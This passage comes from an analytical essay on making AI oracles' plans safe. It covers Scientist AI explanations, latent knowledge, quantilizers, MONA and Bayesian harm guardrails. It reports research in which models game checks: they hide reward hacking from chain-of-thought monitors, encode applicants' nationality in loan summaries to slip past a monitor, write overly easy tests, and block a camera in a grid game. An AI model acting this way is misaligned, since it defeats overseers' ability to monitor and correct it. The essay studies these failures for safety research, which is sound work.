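The time this rule takes grows with the number of papers. STOC's two previous conferences each received about 800, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching them all once would take 694 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

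An oracle's owner could adopt a stricter version, in which nobody would carry out a plan until a person could present it to hostile experts and answer their questions without the oracle's help. This would prevent people from acting on a plan merely because the oracle had been right before, and it would give critics a specific explanation to challenge. But the talk would test whether the speaker knows why the plan works, and it could miss harms that nobody present knows about. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons could have explained very well why they worked as refrigerants, but they didn't know that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer.

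### Questioning the Scientist AI

Readers of a long explanation need to be able to stop at a doubtful sentence and ask about it. The Scientist AI would let them. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give their Predictor a partner called the Explainer. When someone asks a question, the Predictor can answer straight away, or the Explainer can first propose statements that might bear on the answer. The Predictor estimates how likely each of these is to be true, and the final answer averages over the possibilities. With a single proposed statement *z*, the calculation is:

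*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*z* | *x*) × *Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*) + *Q*(not *z* | *x*) × *Q*(*y* | *x*, not *z*)

Suppose the owner of the chip plan asks how likely the molecular machine is to still be copying itself a year after release. The Explainer proposes the statement "sunlight destroys a part that the machine needs". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 90%. It puts the chance of continued copying at 1% if the statement is true and 60% if it is false. The answer is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069, or about 7%.

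The owner learns more from the steps behind the answer than from the answer itself. Nearly nine tenths of the risk comes from the possibility that sunlight doesn't destroy the part. The owner can ask why the Predictor is only 90% sure that it does, and get further statements with their own probabilities, or can test the part under a lamp. If the test raises the probability to 99.9%, the risk of continued copying falls to about 1%.

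Ordinary language models can also give reasons, but a model may write reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The Explainer uses its statements to calculate its answer. Training penalizes the system if the probabilities it gives to the statements don't fit its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues argue that it therefore can't easily produce an explanation that is plausible at every step and harmful at the end.

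But machines can get into sewers, where there is no sunlight. If the Explainer never proposes a statement about darkness, the owner can question every statement in the explanation and still not think to ask about it.

Such a gap could arise in two ways. Perhaps nothing inside the system represents the danger, just as nobody in 1930 knew that the new refrigerants could damage the ozone layer. In that case, questioning can't reveal it. Or perhaps something inside the system does represent the danger, but its answers don't reveal this.

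Getting those answers to match what the system believes is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and two colleagues set it out in 2021 using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera and ask the AI whether the diamond is safe. The AI might answer from its own beliefs about the diamond, or it might predict what a person who saw the footage would conclude. As long as the footage is accurate, both methods give the same answer, so training on questions that people can check doesn't favour either. The answers differ if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. People then need to know what the AI believes, because the footage misleads them.

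The Scientist AI addresses part of this problem. Its training data separate claims from facts, so people can ask it whether the diamond is safe instead of what someone would say. Whenever the data include a person's claim, the Explainer must also assess whether the claim is true, which gives the system practice at judging facts in subjects where most of the evidence is what people have said.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem. The network may contain beliefs that it cannot put into words, so its explanations would omit them. They also cannot rule out a hidden process that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They expect such a process would either show up in its explanations or need many coordinated errors, which their theorem makes unlikely. But the network needs no coordinated errors to leave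 out one dangerous fact that it represents and can't express.

Eli's design has a related weakness. Any plan has more effects than an explanation could list, so the system has to choose which to mention. Eli's oracle would point out the consequences that its model of the user predicts the user would mind most. If the model lacks one of the user's important preferences, the system may rank an abhorrent plan highly, and for the same reason its explanation will omit what is wrong with the plan.

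### Rewarding explanations that people like

Developers can already study written explanations, because today's reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *CoT Monitoring* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o read the reasoning that a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, wrote while working on programming tasks. GPT-4o was looking for reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by tampering with a test that the program should pass. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only what the model did and produced. Owners who face a very long explanation could therefore have a weaker AI that they trust read the parts they don't have time for.

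An obvious next step after the experiment is to penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut. This improved the models as long as the training optimised only lightly against the monitor. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that shows the danger. A penalty for shortcuts was meant to apply elsewhere, but it accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

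Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety report. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the run, while its reasoning mentioned hacking less. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 went unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 went unmentioned. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

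This was one small run, and it produced no released model. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so it was well worth reading. But anyone who judged the training by how often the model discussed shortcuts would have thought it a great success.

Developers may cause the same problem without penalising the reasoning itself. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in simple test environments. When the researchers penalised a model for admitting in its final output that it had cheated, the admission disappeared from its reasoning too.

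People also readily accept wrong explanations. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming.

An oracle's developers could avoid this by never training it on how people respond to its explanations. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and consequence-invariant training would forbid rewards for approval. But even if nobody trains the oracle to hide anything, a careful owner can create some of the same pressure by rejecting alarming plans. Suppose every plan the oracle can offer has a fatal side effect, and each explanation has a 5% chance of omitting it by mistake. An owner who asks for one plan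 has a 5% chance of getting a reassuring explanation, but one who rejects each alarming plan and asks for another has a 64% chance of getting one within 20 plans.

Debate might help with this, because an opponent has a reason to bring up whatever the explanation leaves out. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. Two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, and could support their arguments with quotations that a program had verified. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. So people can judge some answers well even when both debaters have much more information than they do.

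Judging debates about the stories was easier because every fact that mattered was in a text that either debater could quote. If two systems argue about whether the molecular machine will survive in sewers, neither has a text that contains the answer. They may agree on an experiment that would settle it, which is valuable, but they may also both fail to consider sewers in the first place.

Demanding an explanation works best for the kinds of plans people have tried before. If an oracle designs a bridge, engineers can ask about wind, rust, floods and marching soldiers even if the explanation doesn't mention them, because they have a long list of ways bridges have failed, much of it written after accidents. Nobody has such a list for the first machine that spreads across the world and destroys GPUs, and a serious accident might kill everyone who could write one. Eli suggested that people might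 want to use their AIs conservatively and choose plans they can reverse.

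## Accepting only conservative plans: quantilizers and MONA

The second reply to Yudkowsky and Bensinger is to accept only plans that careful people might well have written, even if the oracle could offer something more effective. An owner who can't work out what a brilliant plan will do could ask for a more ordinary one instead. People have been writing plans for thousands of years, and although many went badly, none has killed everyone, so a plan of this kind probably won't either.

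But nobody needs an oracle whose plans are no better than the ones people already write. The reply works only if the oracle's plans can be somewhat better without being much stranger.

### Drawing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a procedure for this called a quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It has four steps:

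1. Start with a base distribution, which is a collection of plans that people consider fairly safe, each with a probability. For example, the probability could be how likely a careful person is to write that plan.
2. Rank the plans by how well each should achieve the goal.
3. Keep the highest-ranked plans until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*, and discard the rest.
4. Draw one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

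If *q* is 1, the procedure just imitates people. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always picking the top-ranked plan.

Suppose doctors write 1,000 plans for reducing cancer, all equally likely, and *q* is 1%. The quantilizer keeps the best ten and draws one at random. Suppose also that one plan would reduce cancer by giving people some other fatal disease first, which is MIRI's example of a perverse solution. That plan might well rank first, since the goal mentions only cancer. If it did, a system that always takes the top plan would choose it every time, the quantilizer would choose it one time in ten, and someone drawing from all 1,000 plans would choose it one time in a thousand.

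### Why the bound holds

Discarding 990 of the plans made each remaining plan 100 times more likely, which is 1/*q*. The procedure can't do more than that to any plan:

chance of drawing a plan ≤ (its base probability) ÷ *q*

The expected harm is each plan's chance multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over all the plans. If no chance has grown by more than a factor of 1/*q*, the total can't have grown by more than that either:

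expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the base distribution) ÷ *q*

With *q* at 0.1, relying on the quantilizer is at most 10 times as harmful as relying on the base distribution, and with *q* at 0.01, at most 100 times. The proof makes no assumption about what the harm is, so the bound covers damage to the ozone layer even if nobody has ever thought of the ozone layer. An explanation of the plan could not cover harm of that kind.

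The random draw is essential. Suppose a system instead scored each plan by its chance of success, subtracted a penalty for strangeness and chose the plan with the highest score. *When to use quantilization*, a post by the researcher Ryan Carey, explains that such a system still tends to settle on one plan, and nothing limits the damage if that plan is harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple will very likely be good, whereas someone who searches as hard as possible for the best apple by a flawed standard may end up with the rotten one.

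### One in a thousand and one in a billion

Suppose one base plan in a million is catastrophic, and the owner sets *q* at one in a thousand. The risk of a catastrophic plan is then at most:

0.000001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.001

That is a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, in return for a plan from the best thousandth of what careful people would write. The risk might be worth taking for a single important project, but not routinely, because an owner who followed 1,000 such plans could face a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

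Now suppose the owner wants to stop every rival AI project, and only one base plan in a billion would do it. To be confident of drawing such a plan, the owner has to set *q* at about one in a billion:

0.000001 ÷ 0.000000001 = 1,000

A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit of 1,000 provides no guarantee. Keeping *q* at one in a thousand would restore the guarantee, but the quantilizer would then find a working plan at most one time in a million.

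This is the critics' trade-off between safe and useful plans in exact form. Let *w* be the share of base plans that would work and *h* the share that are catastrophic. If the ranking puts the working plans first, the chance of drawing one is *w*/*q* until it reaches 1, while the limit on catastrophe is *h*/*q*. Therefore:

limit on catastrophe = chance of success × (*h* ÷ *w*)

The owner can change *q* but not the ratio of *h* to *w*, which depends on the goal and the base distribution. In the first example, if only the best thousandth of plans work, the ratio is one in a thousand. In the second it is 1,000, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success brings the limit up to 1. To get a reliable plan for stopping every rival with at most a 1% risk, the owner would need a base distribution with no more than one catastrophic plan in 100 billion, and nobody could test the plans thoroughly enough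 to confirm that.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes a similar objection without the numbers. If a good long-run future is very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of it.

However, the plan may still be safe even if the bound is useless, because the bound assumes the worst case, in which every catastrophic plan ranks near the top. If catastrophe had nothing to do with rank, the risk would still be one in a million, however small *q* was. If Bensinger is right about what makes plans succeed, the truth is closer to the worst case. With *q* at one in a billion, the quantilizer draws at random from the plans that work, much as in Bensinger's thought experiment, except that it weights them by how likely people are to write them rather than by length. That is an improvement, possibly a large one, but we can't tell how large from the theorem.

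An impatient owner may also find it hard to leave *q* alone, because they would see the plans getting better but not the growing risk. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, while the risk goes up "until (possibly sudden) failure".

### Finding a base distribution to trust

The bound is only relative to the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. The obvious source is a model trained to imitate careful people. Suppose those people would write a catastrophic plan one time in a million, but the model does so one time in 10,000. With *q* at one in a thousand, the bound on the risk is then 10% instead of 0.1%. To notice the error, somebody would have to read tens of thousands of the model's plans and recognise the catastrophic ones. A model of human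 documents might also produce a few plans like those a superhuman author would write, which is the problem Hubinger and colleagues describe, and ranking plans by success would bring those to the top.

What counts as an ordinary plan also changes over time. In 2015, MIRI reasonably hoped that a quantilizer would rarely hand its task to a system that maximises without limit, because doing so would be very unusual under the base distribution. But plans that begin by building a stronger AI are now common among people who work on AI. When OpenAI published its approach to alignment, for example, Rob Bensinger described it as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". The more common such plans become, the less a quantilizer protects against them.

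Ordinary plans may also do a great deal of hidden good and harm that roughly cancel out. Suppose the side effects of an average plan kill ten people and save ten others. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% could kill up to 1,000 people and save none, and still satisfy the bound, which covers only the harm. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. Carey thinks this assumption is the right one for modeling a fully general task, because people's actions can have complicated effects far into the future.

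Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks, each with a reward that left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, a robot that was supposed to hop forward earned its reward for leaning forward. A system trained to maximise the reward leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 also did much better at hopping than plain imitation of the human players, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

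The experiments were small, and the quantilizers only approximated the real procedure. The results are decent evidence that limiting optimisation can work better than maximising a faulty goal, but they provide little evidence about goals that almost no human plan would reach. Carey left open whether anyone could quantilize a task large enough to be pivotal.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer understands

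A quantilizer keeps to plans that people might have written. Another approach lets the system come up with plans that people wouldn't have thought of, as long as they can see why each step is a good idea. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a way to train a system to do this. Rohin Shah, one of the senior researchers on the paper, had discussed dangerous plans with Yudkowsky in 2021.

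In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to take whatever step leads to the most reward in total, including rewards that arrive much later. It can therefore learn an early step that pays off only because of a later one, for reasons nobody understands. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

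MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without looking at what the step led to. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer. Training doesn't encourage the system to learn a clever trick whose benefit comes ten steps later, because the overseer can't see the point of the first step and won't reward it.

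Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and then wrote bad code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests it never saw.

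In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it wrote that the extremely low margin needed careful consideration. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its results.

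The third setting was a small grid on which a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score by getting both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, reports that training with MONA also stopped an agent that had already learned to block the camera from doing so.

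### What MONA gives up

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They think MONA could still produce superhuman systems, but it rules out good strategies that nobody understands along with bad ones. In early 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of that time, whose failures people could usually notice and fix.

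They also discuss how the overseer should decide what to approve. The safest rule is to approve a step only if the overseer could finish the plan themselves. They consider this too restrictive, since judging plans is usually easier than making them, and expect that approving any step whose value the overseer can see will often be right. These two rules correspond roughly to the earlier limits *d*, the hardest plan people can devise, and *c*, the hardest they can safely check. MONA could therefore help if a plan to stop every rival is harder than *d* but easier than *c*. If the plan is harder than *c*, MONA will prevent the system from learning it.

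An owner might try to raise the limit by asking a very accurate forecaster whether each step will lead to a result people like. *MONA three month later* warns against this, because the system would again be rewarded for reaching results that look good, no matter how it reached them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would decide the loan, the hidden signals of the applicant's nationality returned. So the owner can't simply let one oracle approve another's steps.

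MONA doesn't prevent a system from cheating within a single step, and a whole plan in one document is a single step. To benefit from MONA, developers would have to train the oracle to write its plan in pieces small enough for an overseer to judge. Even then, the overseer would mainly judge whether each piece is useful, and could approve every step of a plan with a harmful side effect. MONA does make training less likely to favour plans with flaws the overseer can't see, so any remaining flaws should be more like accidental errors.

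In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the overseer in the grid game with a model that had learned what to approve. In the best run, Heath saw no cheating, but the agent did what the designer intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was perfect. The agent had mostly learned too little to be useful, so this is another case in which a system was safe partly because it achieved little. The experiment was a small pilot on a toy problem, and better training may close much of the gap.

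### Many modest plans in a row

Instead of one plan from the best billionth of human plans, the owner could ask for three in a row, each from the best thousandth. If one base plan in a million is catastrophic at each stage, the risk is at most one in a thousand per stage and about three in a thousand overall. For a single draw with the same total selection, the limit was 1,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Dividing the task into parts seems to let the owner escape the trade-off, and the owner can also check the results of each stage before starting the next.

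Taylor had already found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because limiting each choice separately doesn't limit the harm from a combination of choices. Suppose a disaster requires one particular choice at each of three stages, and people would make each choice one time in a thousand, and so all three one time in a billion. If each choice ranks first at its stage, a quantilizer with *q* set to one in a thousand will make all three every time.

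With an honest oracle, this would happen only by unlucky coincidence, unless something about the goal favours the same kind of choice at every stage, as critics expect. If gathering resources makes success more likely, each stage may give the project slightly more control over electricity, computing and ports, without any one stage looking alarming.

Checks between the stages would catch some of this, since people could notice how much control the project had gained. They work less well for slow harms like the damage to the ozone layer. Checks also take time, and three months of checking after each of ten stages would add up to two and a half years, longer than Yudkowsky expects the first developer's lead to last.

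Ranking the early stages is also difficult, because somebody has to recognise that the first step leads towards the goal before the last step exists. If the only route begins with something like AlphaGo's strange move, a sequence of modest plans will never follow that route.

### Plans that people can undo

If the owner can't tell in advance whether a plan is safe, being able to reverse it would help. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, considers an AI that paints a car pink by building tiny machines that copy themselves. Switching off the AI wouldn't stop the machines it had already built. Yudkowsky's solution is to design the machines so that one instruction makes them all, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves.

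This matters even more for an oracle, because its work is over once people have read the plan, so any way of stopping has to be part of the plan itself. In the plan to destroy the world's AI chips, the molecular machines could be designed to need a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, so that they would all die within a week if people stopped supplying it. This dependence is easier to test than a promise that the machines will leave everything else alone. But the machines could still kill people before they died, and the safeguard would fail if a mutation let some of them live without the chemical.

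Arbital's *Low impact* describes a broader version, an AI that tries to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding all large ones. Critics can answer that a pivotal act is supposed to have an enormous effect. If rivals can rebuild everything as soon as the owner stops, the plan has only delayed them, and if they can't, the plan is hard to call reversible.

This answer is too quick, because a plan can be easy for its owner to undo but hard for a rival. For example, governments can repeal a treaty that no single company can escape. An owner who insisted on such plans would give up some effective ones but would keep a chance to correct mistakes that people notice in time. Sudden harms, and harms that nobody notices until too late, would remain.

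### Goals short of stopping every rival

The owner could also give up on a pivotal act and ask for more modest help, such as ways to detect dangerous training runs or to make other developers' systems safer. Far more than one human plan in a billion would achieve that much, so *q* could be much larger and the bound would be tight enough to be useful again.

Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, that there is no visible way to make all the other developers settle for "safe weak problems" too. One of the most popular modest goals is to use imperfect AI to help align its successors. OpenAI hoped this could work, but Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed.

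The value of a modest success depends on how dangerous each rival is. Suppose ten rivals each have an independent 30% chance of destroying the world. The chance that at least one does so is 97%. Stopping five of them would reduce this only to 83%, which is why Yudkowsky insists on stopping them all. If each rival instead has a 3% chance, the chance that at least one destroys the world is 26%, and stopping five reduces it to 14%. A plan that did this would be well worth a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, even though it falls far short of a pivotal act.

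## Rejecting plans by their probability of harm: the Bayesian oracle

An owner who would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe still has to find out whether a plan's risk is that low. The third reply to Yudkowsky and Bensinger is to have an oracle estimate the risk, and to reject any plan whose estimate is above a set limit. Nobody has to understand the plan, and it doesn't have to resemble anything a person would write.

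The reply works only if the oracle is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the events to which it assigns a probability of 10% happen, and likewise for every other probability. A badly calibrated oracle might assign a 0.1% risk of harm to plans that cause harm 20% of the time.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail and works out the mathematics behind it. The guardrail is a check that runs whenever an AI is about to act and blocks the action if the estimated risk of harm is too high. Nobody can test an AI in advance on everything it might be asked to do, but judging one action in one situation may be manageable. The paper considers agents, but the same check works on a written plan.

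### A committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues compare the method to a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of the world. The theories all fit the evidence equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Before the committee acts, each member estimates how likely the action is to cause harm. Suppose nine members say 0% and the tenth says 90%. The average is 9%, but if the tenth has the correct theory, the real risk is 90%. To be sure it doesn't underestimate the risk, the committee has to use the highest estimate.

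A large committee that did this would never act, because somebody would always predict disaster. But the members are not all equally wise, so the method gives each member's theory a prior probability and updates it to a posterior, as the Scientist AI does. The owner needs to know how implausible a pessimistic theory must become before it is safe to ignore.

The true risk is easiest to bound if the data are independent samples from one unchanging source, like repeated tosses of the same coin. The true theory's posterior then approaches 1. Suppose the oracle multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the highest product. By Proposition 3.3, after enough data, the chance of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true risk. But the proposition gives no way to tell how much data is enough. Real data also rarely come from an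 unchanging source, especially if people act on the oracle's answers and so change what it observes later.

### The bound

Proposition 4.3 doesn't need independent samples. Let *i* be any of the theories, *i*\* the true one, *D* the data so far, *H* the harm and *x* the plan. The owner chooses a failure rate δ, which is how often the guarantee may turn out to be false. With probability at least 1 − δ:

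P(*H* | *i*\*, *x*, *D*) ≤ highest value of [P(*i* | *D*) × P(*H* | *i*, *x*, *D*)] ÷ [δ × P(*i*\*)]

The left side is the true risk. The right side is the highest product, across theories, of a theory's posterior and the chance of harm under that theory, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. The proposition assumes that the true theory is on the oracle's list with a prior above zero, and that the oracle calculates these probabilities exactly.

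The proof depends on how far bad luck can lower the true theory's posterior. Imagine a share whose price is always 1 divided by that posterior. Bengio and colleagues prove that the price never rises on average. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, the price starts at 100. For the posterior to fall to 0.001, the price would have to rise tenfold, to 1,000. The chance of this ever happening is at most one in ten, because otherwise people could expect to profit by buying the share at 100 and selling it if it reached 1,000.

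So with 90% probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below 0.001, which is δ times its prior. The true theory is one of the theories the oracle compares, so the highest product is at least the true theory's posterior times the true risk. Dividing the highest product by 0.001, which is no larger than that posterior, therefore gives a number at least as high as the true risk.

### A plan that the oracle cannot certify

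Suppose, then, that the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the owner sets δ at 0.1. Under one theory, with a posterior of 0.001, a certain plan is sure to do harm. Under all the others it is harmless. The two ways of judging the plan give very different results:

average risk = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001, or 0.1%

bound = (0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 1

Every probability is at most 1, so a bound of 1 does not let the oracle certify the plan. A guardrail that used the average and a limit of 1% would have allowed it. Both calculations are correct, but if the priors are sensible, the average is the better guide to a single decision. The bound is for an owner who wants a guarantee whichever theory is true. Unlucky observations could have reduced the true theory's posterior to 0.001, so the pessimistic theory may be the true one.

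Tests can help lower the bound, which reaches 1% when the pessimistic theory's posterior falls to about 0.00001. If the theory implies that each trial in a sealed tank has a 50% chance of showing the harm, each clean trial roughly halves its posterior, and seven clean trials are enough. But these trials would not lower the posterior of a theory under which the plan is harmless in a tank but deadly outdoors.

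The example also favors the method by allowing a 10% chance that the guarantee is false, which is far too high for a plan that might kill everyone. If the owner wants that chance to be one in a million, any theory under which harm is certain makes the bound useless if its posterior probability is above one in 100 million.

A prior of 0.01 is also optimistic. Under the Scientist AI's preference for short theories, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about one in 10³⁰. A second theory could be identical except that it predicts this one new plan will kill everyone, which takes another 20 bits to describe. Both theories fit all past data equally well, so the second stays about a millionth as probable as the first, however much data the oracle collects. It adds at most one in a million to the average risk, but if the true theory's posterior is close to 1, the bound is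 about 10²⁵.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that some simple theories might treat harmless actions as harmful and still fit an arbitrarily large dataset. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour for the AI to learn from. This could work for driving a car, but a mentor can't demonstrate a plan that nobody has carried out.

The paper's Proposition 4.5 gives a tighter bound by excluding the least plausible theories. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a set fraction of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. If the fraction is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory is kept with probability at least 1 − δ.

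In the example, the required share would be just under 0.001, so the pessimistic theory is still included and the bound is still 1. If the theory's posterior were 0.0005, Proposition 4.3 would give a bound of 0.5, while Proposition 4.5 would exclude the theory and give a bound of 0. The tighter bound makes the method more useful, but a small difference in one theory's plausibility can determine whether a plan is rejected.

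### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are present or absent, and each feature adds either one point or nothing to the lever's average payout. The agent sees which features each lever has but not which of them add points. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible theories about which features do, all equally likely at the start. Payouts also vary at random, so the agent learns only a little from each pull.

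If a payout is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent prefers levers that it expects to pay well, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. This setup is meant to represent cases where a goal such as profit conflicts with safety. The experiment consisted of 10,000 games of at most 25 pulls each.

The experiment compared four guardrails, each of which blocked any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a limit. One used the average over all the theories, and two used the theories selected by Propositions 3.3 and 4.5. The fourth used the true theory, which would not be available in practice, to show what perfect knowledge could achieve.

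With a low limit, the cheating guardrail prevented nearly all explosions. With a limit of 10%, explosions were common even with perfect knowledge, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. The plain average allowed no explosions at low limits but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

The results for the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on the required share. When the share was close to zero, the guardrail kept nearly all the theories and blocked almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward. When it was close to 1, the guardrail blocked hardly anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as restrictive as the strictest versions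 of the one based on Proposition 4.5.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 90% guarantee requires a share below about one in 10,000, which is at the strict end. With larger shares, the estimate still exceeded the true risk much more often than the proposition guarantees. But the estimate was usually too low for levers whose true chance of exploding was 50%. It did well overall because of the less dangerous levers, where an underestimate matters least.

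The trade-off between caution and usefulness appeared even under ideal conditions, which is good evidence that it is real. The true theory was on the list, harm had an exact definition, and there were few enough theories for a computer to check them all. None of these conditions would hold for the plan to destroy the world's AI chips.

### Comparing an answer with no answer

The 2026 paper on the Scientist AI uses a different rule. Its guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds it. The comparison uses log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

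rise = log-odds of *H* if the system releases the answer − log-odds of *H* if it withholds the answer

The system withholds the answer if the rise is equal to or greater than a threshold α.

Log-odds make the rule strict where harm would otherwise be very unlikely. An answer that raises the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand increases the log-odds by 6.9, while one that raises it from 50% to 50.1%, almost the same absolute increase, increases them by only 0.004. So if α were 1 and the risk without the plan were one in a million, the plan with an average risk of 0.1% would fail this test, although it passed a flat limit of 1%. The rule uses the system's average estimate rather than the most pessimistic plausible theory, so Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative α to allow for errors.

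They also point out that many answers could each pass and still do harm together. Suppose α is 0.05 and the owner acts on 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by slightly less than α. If the rises add up, the odds of harm increase almost 150-fold, and a risk of one in a million becomes about one in 7,000. One solution they mention is to limit the total rise across all answers.

The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. A plan to stop every rival AI project is such a case. Suppose *H* is the event that everyone dies within 20 years for any reason. The owner believes that rivals make this 50% likely, and that the plan would reduce the risk to 30%, all of it from side effects of the plan. The log-odds of *H* fall, so the system releases the plan. If *H* is instead the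 event that the plan itself kills everyone, its probability rises from zero to 30%, so the system withholds the plan.

An owner could defend either definition. But under the first, the guardrail depends on the owner's opinion of the rivals, and the more the owner fears them, the more dangerous the plans the guardrail will allow.

### Harms that no theory describes

Critics can object that the oracle can't warn people about a harm that none of its theories includes. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what happens when the true theory is missing from the oracle's list. Suppose the coin is fair, but the oracle considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other for as long as the tosses continue. Once there have been 18 more heads than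 tails, the oracle gives the first theory a probability above 99.9%. After 1,000 tosses, it is more likely than not to give one of the two wrong theories a probability that high.

One reply is to make the list of theories as long as possible. The 2026 design allows theories written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length, so almost any theory people could express has a prior probability above zero. In principle, the true theory is then on the list, but a real system can examine only a small part of it.

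A better reply is that a theory can give a harm a probability without describing how it comes about. Suppose 2 of every 100 chemicals that industry had released on a large scale had done serious, unexpected damage. An oracle in 1930 could then have given chlorofluorocarbons a risk of about 2% without any theory about ozone, and an owner with a limit of 0.1% would have rejected them. That owner would also have rejected the 98 chemicals that did no such damage. This method needs a record of similar cases, which the chip plan lacks.

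### Deciding what counts as harm

The 2024 paper treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leaves it to future work to find data that would teach an oracle to recognise it. In the 2026 paper, people describe the harm in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition good enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough, since it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

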